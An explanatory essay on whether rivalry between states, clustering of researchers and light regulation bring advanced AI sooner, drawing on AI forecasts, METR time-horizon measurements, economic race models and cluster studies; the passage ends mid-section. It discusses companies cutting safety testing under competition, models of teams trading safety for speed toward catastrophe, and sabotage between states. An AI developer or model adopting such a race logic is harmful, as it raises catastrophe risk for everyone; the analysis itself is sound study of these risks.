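# Do rivalry between states, clusters of researchers and light regulation bring advanced AI sooner?

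## What is claimed, and what "sooner" means

People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often make three claims together: that rivalry between states brings advanced AI sooner, that gathering researchers in a few places does the same, and that breakthroughs come where rules are lightest. They argue that rivals spend more and wait less. In their view, talented people working nearby also make each other more productive, because they trade ideas and can change employers without moving house. And work moves to where the law allows it, so a strict country may lose its researchers to a lax one while the research goes on. The main counterargument is that if a few companies in a few places build all the most capable systems, a government has few premises to inspect and few executives to persuade, so the field may be easier to slow.

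Saying that rivalry brings AI sooner means comparing the actual world with a counterfactual one that lacks only the rivalry. Nobody can observe that other world, so the evidence is always indirect. The claim also depends on what level of ability counts as advanced AI. An *AI timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, so two people with different levels in mind can give very different dates without disagreeing.

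The level people mention most is *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), but its meaning varies. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. The papers in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, each use their own definition. The editors found that most of these definitions share the idea of a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person, across a general range and with some autonomy. Neither definition specifies which people the system should be compared with or how many tasks it must do. CNAS also allows that AGI might emerge gradually and out of sight, which would leave no clear date to bring forward.

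The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, avoids this problem by defining milestones as choices an employer would make. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the group's latest forecast, uses two milestones. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" exists roughly when a company would rather replace all its human researchers with automated ones than employ the world's best human team without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Both would probably be reached first at a *frontier company*, one of the few firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable models.

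### What goes into AI progress

Four inputs produce a more capable model. *Compute* is the computing power of the specialised chips that companies use to train, test and run models. Researchers and engineers decide what to build and make it work. Data includes text, images and, increasingly, practice problems that a model can learn from by trial and error. Better methods let a company get more ability out of the same chips and data.

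Forecasters often combine compute and methods into one quantity, *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If a company triples its computation and its researchers find a way to train an equally good model with half the computation, effective compute rises sixfold. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate how much effective compute a milestone needs, then use a model to project when a company will have it.

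The inputs depend on each other. Researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, and experiments need chips, so a company that doubles its staff without buying hardware should expect less than twice as many discoveries. The inputs also can't grow at the same rate forever. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected growth in training compute and human labour to slow, and AI progress to slow with it unless AI took over enough of the research to compensate.

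AI has begun to do some research work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company also warned that research has many potential bottlenecks, and that overall progress would probably grow more slowly than the amount of code written and the number of experiments run.

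Data affects which abilities improve fastest. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. This works best when a computer can do the scoring. The research group Epoch AI found that progress had recently sped up on three measures of AI ability, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

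The three claims concern different inputs. Rivalry mainly raises spending on chips and salaries. Clusters, places where many people in the same field live and work, are supposed to help the same number of researchers produce more and better methods. Lighter rules remove the wait for data centre permits, access to data or permission to run experiments. Increasing an input that is already plentiful will not move the date much, even if the claim about it is true.

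### Earlier arrival, catching up and earlier release

"Accelerate" has at least three meanings in these arguments, and evidence for one of them often turns up as support for another.

*Earlier arrival* means that the world reaches a milestone before it otherwise would have. If companies would have automated AI research in 2032 without a rivalry but do it in 2029 with one, the rivalry has brought the milestone forward by three years.

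*Catching up* means that one country gains on another without changing the date when the technology first exists anywhere. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the recipe. China would then have the technology earlier than it could have managed alone, but the date of the first such system, the American one, would be the same.

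*Earlier release* means that the public gets a product sooner although the research went no faster. Suppose a company cuts safety testing from three months to one because a competitor is about to launch. Customers get the model two months early, but the researchers finished it no sooner than they otherwise would have.

Some notation distinguishes these meanings. Let *A* and *B* be the dates on which two rival countries reach a milestone, and let *W* = min(*A*, *B*) be the date on which the world first reaches it. The public gets the technology at *W* + *d*, where *d* is the delay between building a system and releasing it. Earlier arrival lowers *W*. Catching up lowers the later of *A* and *B* but does not change *W*. Earlier release reduces *d*.

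The distinction between earlier release and earlier arrival affects what counts as evidence. Miles Brundage, one of the contributors to Kreps and colleagues, argues that fierce competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety and security. If he is right, that is good evidence of earlier release but weak evidence of earlier arrival, because a company can skip tests on a finished model without learning to build the next one any faster. The two effects can still reinforce each other. A product on sale earns money for more chips, and a close rival may frighten the leader into spending more, but these are further causal steps that need their own evidence.

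"Race" is just as ambiguous, because two countries can compete hard over AI without pursuing the same milestone. The RAND editors point to a separate article in which Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre count five different races between the United States and China alone. CNAS doubts that AGI guides China's AI community in the way it guides Silicon Valley's.

### Concentrated researchers, companies and chips

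"Concentration" needs the same treatment. AI can be concentrated in three ways.

- Researchers: many of the people who do the work live near one another.
- Companies: a few firms train all the most capable models, wherever their staff live.
- Chips: a few owners, or a few sites, hold most of the computing power.

Concentrations of researchers, companies and chips often go together, but they need not. Two hundred small firms in one city would bring researchers close together while dividing the industry among many companies, and one large company with laboratories on three continents would do the reverse. Chips can be thousands of miles from the researchers who use them, because researchers can start training runs over a network and a data centre needs cheap electricity more than it needs to be near them. Splitting a frontier company into two competitors on the same street would barely change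 how concentrated the researchers are.

The argument that clusters speed discovery depends on researchers being near each other. It works as well when they have many employers as when they have one, and perhaps better, since people take what they know from job to job. The oversight argument depends mostly on companies and chips. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and firms that would enforce common standards for telling military AI from civilian AI. Such a cartel needs a small number of important members, and it matters little whether their engineers work near each other. CNAS wants the United States to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI. Chips are the easiest of those inputs to count because, unlike ideas, they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power.

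The cluster argument and the oversight argument can both be true, because they concern different kinds of concentration. A dense population of researchers could speed discovery, while a small number of chip owners could make it easier to slow AI development down.

### How fast AI is moving now

The most widely used measure of pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its unit is the *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

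*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *k* sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The result describes how hard a task the model can do. It does not describe how long the model can work by itself, and models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, and the figure had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth has been faster with more recent models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on METR's chart as four months, which multiplies the horizon by eight in a year, compared with a little over three when it doubles every seven months.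 In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added tasks that take people far longer and tasks that are more open-ended, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially.

The trend is more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but the check did not test for this possible bias.

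A more serious dispute is over how much the tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and the people it times are new to them, like a new hire. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that benchmark scores imply with what OpenAI and Google measured on their own employees' work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's in-house figure had grown much more slowly than the forecasts predicted. The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up to the company's September post. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

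AI models also lag in judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. But ratings on such tasks have risen from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for the newest models.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential material to study progress inside one company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most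 informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers". "Acceleration" here is also measured against a different baseline, the company's own past. At double the pace, four years of remaining work would take two, but the estimate does not show how much of the doubling was caused by rivalry.

That estimate was the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's new forecast. On November 10, 2026, everyone who wrote the update said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. They estimated the 'Superhuman AI Researcher' date in several ways. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff reports of how much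 AI speeds up their work gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that matched METR's estimate. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because several of the methods rely on the same evidence from the same company.

The group's dates have also moved a good deal. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), its best-known scenario, treated 2027 as the most likely year for AGI, with median dates somewhat later. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that actual progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that to 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. As late as August, the group's most aggressive model put the chance of the AI-driven speed-up that the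 group now infers from METR's report below 4%. Forecasts that change this much in a year deserve wide error bars, although every change since February has been towards earlier dates.

The 2027 forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues are urging one. It therefore applies only if the competitors keep going, and it gives no date for a world without the competition. If a Superhuman AI Researcher is due in mid-2027, nothing that happens after December 2026, including more rivalry, can bring it forward by much more than six months, whereas a decision to slow down could delay it by years. On a timeline that short, rivalry matters mainly because it affects whether anyone decides to slow down.

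## The case that rivalry between states brings advanced AI sooner

If a government expects its rivals to keep developing AI, slowing down its own AI companies looks dangerous. Most people who believe that rivalry speeds AI up start from this argument. Mateusz, a writer at the research group Convergence Analysis, collected early versions of it. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned the US Senate that regulation could slow American industry and let China or someone else progress faster. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, had already said that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". By July 2025 the argument was American policy. In *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House declared the country "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and Asia Times reported that the plan compared this to the space race.

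A race also gives people a ready answer to objections about safety. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the argument, gives examples. Vice President Vance said in Paris that only American leadership could "safeguard American AI", and Google told the US government that protecting national security required a "pro-innovation approach". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) puts the reasoning into a formula for a country's security:

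*U* = *m*(own) − *ψ* × *m*(rival)

Here *m* is AI capability and *ψ* measures how much a country minds the other's strength. If a country pauses for safety work, its *U* falls for as long as the other keeps going, even if the work is well worth doing. If safety work slows capability growth, both countries cut it to the lowest level they can get away with. This result depends heavily on that condition, because nobody has a reason to drop safety work that also makes a model more useful.

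Rivalry could also bring more money to AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. "As the race to AGI intensifies, the national security state will get involved," he wrote in the chapter *IV. The Project*, and he predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Kannegieter (2024), a critic, quotes his view that "the free world's very survival" is at stake. Aschenbrenner noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost 0.4% of US GDP at their peak, which would be about $100 billion a year today. But according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, that was roughly the yearly investment already committed to Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. Rivalry would therefore add less through an Apollo-sized programme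 than Aschenbrenner's comparison suggests, unless fear of China also drives the private investment.

Rivalry can also create new projects. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first, and Mateusz warns that China might respond with its own. A company can provoke this kind of reaction without any government project. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites evidence that Chinese military researchers connected AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system, with American capabilities more broadly.

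Some critics who deplore the race between states agree with Aschenbrenner that it brings advanced AI sooner. An article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes two governments that know the technology is unsafe but build it anyway, because each is more afraid of the other getting it first. The article concludes that in a winner-takes-all race, building more chips and bigger models "only accelerates the timeline to the crash".

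Others doubt that China is racing towards AGI. Mateusz found no clear statement from the Chinese Communist Party either way, and the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission had cited no evidence of such an intention. An American crash programme might therefore start the race that its backers want to win. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country can influence whether its opponent races, through deterrence and cooperation. These are good objections to racing as a policy, but they don't refute the claim that rivalry brings advanced AI sooner, since a Chinese programme that existed only because of an American one would be the kind of extra effort that rivalry is said to produce.

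### How a second project shortens the wait

Economists have modelled races like this since the 1970s, usually with companies competing for a patent. In Loury's (1979) *Market Structure And Innovation*, *n* identical firms each invest some amount, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. The timing of success is uncertain, but a firm's investment determines its *hazard rate*, *h*, the chance per year that it succeeds, given that it has not succeeded yet. If *h* stays constant, a firm working alone takes 1/*h* years on average to succeed.

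When several firms work independently, their hazard rates add up, so the expected wait until somebody succeeds is

1 / (*n* × *h*)

A project with a 10% chance of success each year takes 10 years on average to succeed. With two such projects, the average wait for the first success is about 5 years, and with five it is about 2. The wait is shorter because there are more chances of an early success, even though no project works any faster.

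An extra rival also changes how much the others spend. In Loury's model, each firm commits its whole budget at the start. Another competitor lowers its chance of winning, so it commits less. The first success still comes sooner because the extra project more than makes up for the cuts. Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, changed one assumption and found the opposite effect on spending. Their firms pay running costs until somebody succeeds. A new rival shortens the time each firm expects to pay, which makes intense effort cheaper, so each firm works harder. AI companies have both kinds of cost, since they commit money to data centres in advance and pay salaries and electricity bills as they go. The two models differ on how each company would respond to a new rival, but both predict an earlier first success.

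Neither result always holds. Sah and Stiglitz argued in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry* that total research need not depend on the number of firms. The calculation above holds only if the projects are independent and luck plays a large part. If American and Chinese researchers use the same approach, an obstacle that stops one group will probably stop the other, so the second project adds little. If reaching AGI took a known amount of work, two identical projects would finish on the same day, and the wait would be as long as with one.

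### Splitting the same resources

The example also assumes that the second project brings its own money and people. That may be reasonable for two countries, because China's researchers and power stations would not all move to America if the rivalry ended. But the projects share a limited supply of some inputs, such as chips from the same factories, so one can get more only if the other gets less.

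So suppose instead that total resources stay fixed and rivalry splits them into two equal halves. Let each project's hazard rate be proportional to its resources raised to the power *a*. Each half-size project has a hazard rate of 10% × (1/2)^*a*, and the two together give an expected wait of

10 × 2^(*a* − 1) years

| *a* | One full-size project | Two half-size projects | Combined resources two projects need to match one |
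|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 7.1 years | 50% |
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 100% |
| 1.5 | 10 years | 14.1 years | 126% |

When *a* is below 1, a project that loses half its resources keeps more than half its chance of success, so splitting resources between projects brings the breakthrough sooner. When *a* is above 1, the project keeps less than half its chance, so splitting delays the breakthrough.

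Large training runs are the main reason to think that *a* might exceed 1. Two companies with half the chips each cannot simply combine their runs, so each trains a smaller model or takes longer to train a full-size one. If some ability appears only in models above a certain size, half the compute may give a company much less than half the chance of reaching it. Loury similarly allowed for an initial range of spending in which each extra dollar is worth more than the last.

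In much of AI research, though, people run many small experiments, the best ideas tend to get tried first, and two teams may explore directions that a single management would have ruled out. These conditions point to a lower *a*. The same industry could have a low *a* for ideas and a high one for the final training run.

The last column shows how much rivalry must raise total resources for two projects to do as well as one. Even with *a* at 1.5, an increase of 26% is enough, and a larger one puts the two projects ahead. Believers in rivalry therefore have to show that fear of losing brings in enough extra money and talent to offset any inefficiency from dividing the work.

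### Level rivals and distant ones

A rival about to overtake is more threatening than one far behind. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, modelled a race with several steps, in which competitors see each other's progress and luck affects how fast each advances. In their model, the leader makes more effort than the follower, and effort rises as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found much the same in a two-stage patent race, where both firms work harder if the follower catches up.

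On this theory, a rival that catches up can bring advanced AI sooner by giving the leader more reason to hurry. A Chinese company could, for example, close the gap with the American leader by distillation, which means training its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A policy that widens the gap would give the leader less reason to hurry.

In an earlier model without luck, however, Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the eventual winner often behaves exactly as if the rival did not exist, and that competition has an effect only in the first stage, if at all. Gilbert's (2006) survey of this literature, *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains why. When success depends mainly on accumulated work, a follower that falls far enough behind can't win, so it gives up and the leader can take its time.

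Gilbert also describes simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski in which the follower works harder than the leader. The leader can do less because its past research already gives it a good chance of success. In a laboratory experiment where people played Harris and Vickers's 1987 race, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only slightly behind, and investment mostly did not respond to the gap as predicted. The paper on the experiment, also called *Racing with uncertainty*, concludes that the theory has only limited support.

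In data on real industries, innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, followed 311 firms listed in London across 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and treated thinner profit margins as a sign of stronger competition. Innovation peaked at a level of competition near the middle of the industries studied. Because innovation can itself change competition, they also used policy changes that altered competition for unrelated reasons, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations, and found a similar curve.

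Their explanation involves two kinds of firm. Firms that are level with each other innovate to escape competition that is reducing their profits. Firms that are behind have less reason to innovate, because fierce competition will take away whatever they gain by catching up. As competition increases, more industries end up with a leader and a laggard, and the discouraging effect on laggards starts to outweigh the incentive for level firms to innovate.

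The study doesn't show where AI sits on the curve. It measured profit margins, whereas the argument about states concerns how many there are and how close they are to each other. States also have motives that a British manufacturer lacks. A government that expects its rival to dominate it may keep spending long after a company would have given up, which would weaken the discouragement that bends the curve down.

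### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built the model that most later work on AI races starts from. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

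A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the others. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while one with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is high, skill matters more than willingness to take risks.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. Against this, it makes disaster more likely by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

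*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*)

or at complete safety if that figure is 1 or more. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. With *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about where teams stand in the race makes things worse because it lets teams judge when taking risks will help them. A team that knows it is weak will cut safety to compensate, and a leader that sees a close rival will do the same to stay ahead. If no team knows where it stands, each has less reason to take risks.

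There are exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, because in that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat a large field. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own when skill matters little and enmity is low.

The model is about risk and does not include time. A team's score determines only whether it wins. If every team cut safety by the same amount, the same team would still win, and the model would not show it finishing any sooner. The model predicts earlier arrival only with the added assumption that safety work diverts time or computer chips from building the system, as a long programme of safety research might.

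Some experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants' choices depended on their position in the race, their opponent's behaviour and how the first round went. These findings came from analyses that the researchers had not planned in advance. Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without one.

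### Models of states racing to AGI

Researchers have recently modelled when a state would choose to race at all. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause or race towards artificial superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all economically relevant work. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of researchers. The choice depends on how far ahead one state is, how much better off the winner is than the loser, how uncertain the technology is, and how bad each state thinks losing control would be.

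When two states are nearly level and expect little enough harm from a catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome. If the states expect very great harm, both pause without needing to trust each other. In between, both may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the state behind takes the chance to race. The model's results match Harris and Vickers's finding that close rivals are the most likely to sprint, but they also show that enough fear of the technology can outweigh fear of the rival.

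Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, disagrees, and gives a formal version of the argument in the Lowy article. Suppose that deploying AGI might cause a disaster that would hurt every country equally. A country that waits faces the same risk as one that deploys, because its rival deploys instead. The size of the disaster cancels out of the comparison, so a bigger disaster does not make waiting more attractive. Both countries deploy earlier than would be best for their joint welfare.

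The answer depends mainly on whether one side's waiting could lead the other to wait too. Tan studies a race already under way, in which each country assumes the other will accelerate. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a pause by one side can make it worthwhile for the other to pause. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied two firms that can keep adjusting their speed. They found that racing is the only stable outcome when the risk of disaster is low, and holding back is the only stable outcome when it is high. Tan's result is also about when countries deploy a system, so on its own it predicts earlier release, not earlier development.

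Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much racing speeds up AI development, though the model covers a race between three companies rather than states. It looks at a "takeoff period", from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months when the companies race and 69 months when a common rule sets the same research effort for all of them.

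Only one side of the large gap between 18 and 69 months is a result of the model. The 69 months is calculated, while the 18 months is an assumption from an AI Futures Project scenario. Speed also responds weakly to research effort in the model. If companies cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50% to 25%, the period grows only from 18 months to 22. By Gan's formula, a 69-month period implies a share of about 0.06%, which is close to a halt. The companies would accept this because, in the model, full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe. The two figures therefore compare a race with a near-halt caused by fear of disaster, and companies that thought the danger was small would choose a much smaller delay.

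Gan's model also leaves out the possibility that rivalry increases spending on compute. In the model, total compute doubles every six months whatever the companies do, so rivalry can only change how they divide it between research, safety and customers. If Aschenbrenner is right that fear of China would lead to more spending on data centres, that effect would be in addition to any the model shows.

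### How rivalry can slow research

The fear that raises spending can also stop useful knowledge from spreading. A country that worries about a rival may tell its companies to publish less, and researchers elsewhere then have to rediscover what they could have read. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a country six months behind the leader that advances partly by its own research and partly by *diffusion*, knowledge that reaches it from the leader. In this model, diffusion closes about 11% of the capability gap each month and accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Both figures are derived from a scenario in which the follower would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, and neither was measured.

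Secrecy would badly slow such a follower, but it would delay the first advanced AI only if the leader was also learning from the follower, or if the leading country's own companies stopped learning from each other. Secrecy makes researchers less productive, but it also gives their employers more reason to push them. Fudenberg and Koh found that it is harder for firms to hold back together when they can hide new capabilities from each other. In Gan's model of competing companies, full and immediate publication slows the race because no company can get ahead.

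Economists have long recognised the cost of duplicated work. In Loury's model, each firm invests more than would be best for society, and too many firms enter. But duplication wastes money more than time. When two laboratories run the same failed experiment, the breakthrough comes later only if one of them would otherwise have used the chips and people for something more promising. Duplication mostly adds expense when chips are plentiful, but it delays progress by months when they are scarce.

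Rivalry can also keep researchers apart. Governments that fear spies may refuse visas, demand security clearances and discourage joint projects. A researcher who would have done their best work in California may then stay in Beijing, speeding up the Chinese project and slowing the American one. If the American project is ahead, the world's first advanced AI arrives later. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race will make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on essential safety research. If unsolved safety problems eventually stop companies from using their best systems, the lack of cooperation could delay progress as well as make it more dangerous.

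Finally, a state can try to hold its rival back. In *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national competition, an arms race can give each country a reason to obstruct the other's build-up. Export controls on chips are the mildest example. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, discusses cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination, which the attacker might be able to keep secret. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, cites a war game in which states that were losing the race regularly went to war with the leader.

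Whether sabotage or chip restrictions delay the first advanced AI depends on which country they harm. Denying chips to a country in second place slows that country but does not directly slow the leader. An attack on the leader can delay the first advanced AI anywhere, and rivals have most reason to attack a country that is about to win. Even the threat of attack can slow the leader, because it may have to spend money and time hiding or hardening its data centres instead of building AI.

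## The case that gathering researchers in a few places speeds discovery

The argument for clusters is that the same researchers, with the same budget, discover more when they work near others in their field. Unlike the argument about rivalry, it doesn't depend on extra money or people. If this is right, a country reaches a breakthrough sooner by letting its researchers crowd into a few expensive cities than by spreading them out.

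Researchers are concentrated in a few places. Moretti (2021), in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, found that the ten largest clusters in the United States held 69% of the country's inventors in computer science, 77% in semiconductors and 59% in biology. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Infrastructure Issue Brief* (2026) adds that technology clusters account for a growing share of American patents, because talent, capital and specialised infrastructure remain scarce and stay where they are. Companies pay high rents and salaries to be in these places, so they presumably benefit. But they may benefit only because they can hire better people there, even if the cluster doesn't make anyone more productive.

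### Why neighbours might help each other

The economist Alfred Marshall gave the classic account in 1890. In a district where many people follow the same trade, he wrote, "the mysteries of the trade become no mysteries". A researcher who mentions a problem over lunch may learn that somebody nearby solved it last year. News of failures can be even more useful, because journals rarely publish experiments that didn't work, and a warning from a friend at another laboratory may save a team a month. AnnaLee Saxenian's *Regional Advantage* (1994), which compared Silicon Valley with the Route 128 district around Boston, described how freely engineers in the Valley discussed technical problems with people from competing firms.

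Large clusters also make it easier to find the right job or partner. A laboratory that needs someone to write fast code for an unusual chip may find nobody in a small city and ten candidates in a large one. People with complementary skills are more likely to meet, and if a partnership fails, each can find another partner without moving.

People also take know-how with them when they change employers. Much of what an engineer knows is hard to write down, such as how to tell early that a long training run is going wrong. A competitor can get that knowledge by hiring the engineer, who is more likely to accept if the new office is a few miles from the old one.

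Job moves probably help followers catch up more than they bring the next milestone forward, but conversation and better matching can help at the frontier.

The law affects how easily people change jobs. A non-compete clause is a promise in an employment contract not to join or found a competing business for some time after leaving. California has refused to enforce most of these clauses since 1872, while Massachusetts courts did enforce them. In *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999), the legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued that this helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128 in Massachusetts. Saxenian had attributed Silicon Valley's lead to business culture, but Gilson thought the law had shaped the culture.

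Gilson reasoned that every employer would like to keep its own staff while hiring other people's. If the law allows non-competes, most employers will use them, and know-how will stop circulating even though the whole district would be better off if it kept circulating. California's rule removes that option for every employer. The rule is a regulation, since it limits the contracts that companies can write, so if Gilson is right, Silicon Valley owes part of its success to a restriction on business. That benefit was also a lucky accident, because California adopted the rule decades before it had an electronics industry.

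Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer (2006) tested part of this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley*. College-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters in other states. They also moved often in other Californian computer clusters, as Gilson's explanation predicts. But outside the computer industry, Californians changed jobs no more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the full explanation. Frequent moves also don't prove that discovery is faster, because a company has less reason to pay for research if it expects its engineers to take their knowledge to a competitor. The cluster gains only if the shared know-how is worth more than the research that companies decide not to do.

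### The growth of knowledge

Economists often describe discovery with an equation from Charles Jones's *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995):

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^*φ*

*A* is the stock of knowledge, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast it grows. *L* is the number of researchers, and *δ* is their basic productivity. The exponent *φ* describes how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if existing knowledge makes further discoveries easier, and negative if researchers make the easy discoveries first, leaving the harder ones for later.

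The exponent *λ*, usually between 0 and 1, measures how far extra researchers duplicate each other's work. With *λ* at 1, there is no duplication, and doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of discovery. With *λ* at 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by about 41%, since 2^0.5 is about 1.41. If a breakthrough requires a fixed amount of new knowledge and *φ* is zero, the extra researchers shorten a ten-year wait to about 7.1 years, compared with five years if there were no duplication.

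Gathering researchers leaves *L* unchanged. It raises *δ* if neighbours make each other more productive. It may also raise *λ*, because people who hear about each other's work early can avoid repeating it. But it could instead lower *λ*, because researchers who see each other every week tend to read the same papers and get excited about the same ideas. Twenty teams in one city may then try variations on a single approach and neglect the alternatives.

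Jones's equation leaves out equipment, so it overstates what neighbours add when a laboratory is short of chips.

### Moretti's estimate

Moretti, an economist at Berkeley, tried to measure how much a cluster adds to each inventor's output. He used American patents filed between 1971 and 2007 and followed 109,846 inventors in the top tenth by number of patents. He divided the country into 179 city regions and patents into five broad fields, and defined a cluster as everyone patenting in one field in one city region in one year. He divided credit for each shared patent equally among its inventors.

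Moretti compared each inventor with the same person at other times, as they moved or as the cluster around them grew or shrank. Comparing inventors in large clusters with those in small ones would be misleading if talented people choose large clusters. He also allowed for the inventor's employer and for anything that affected a whole city in a given year, such as a new airport.

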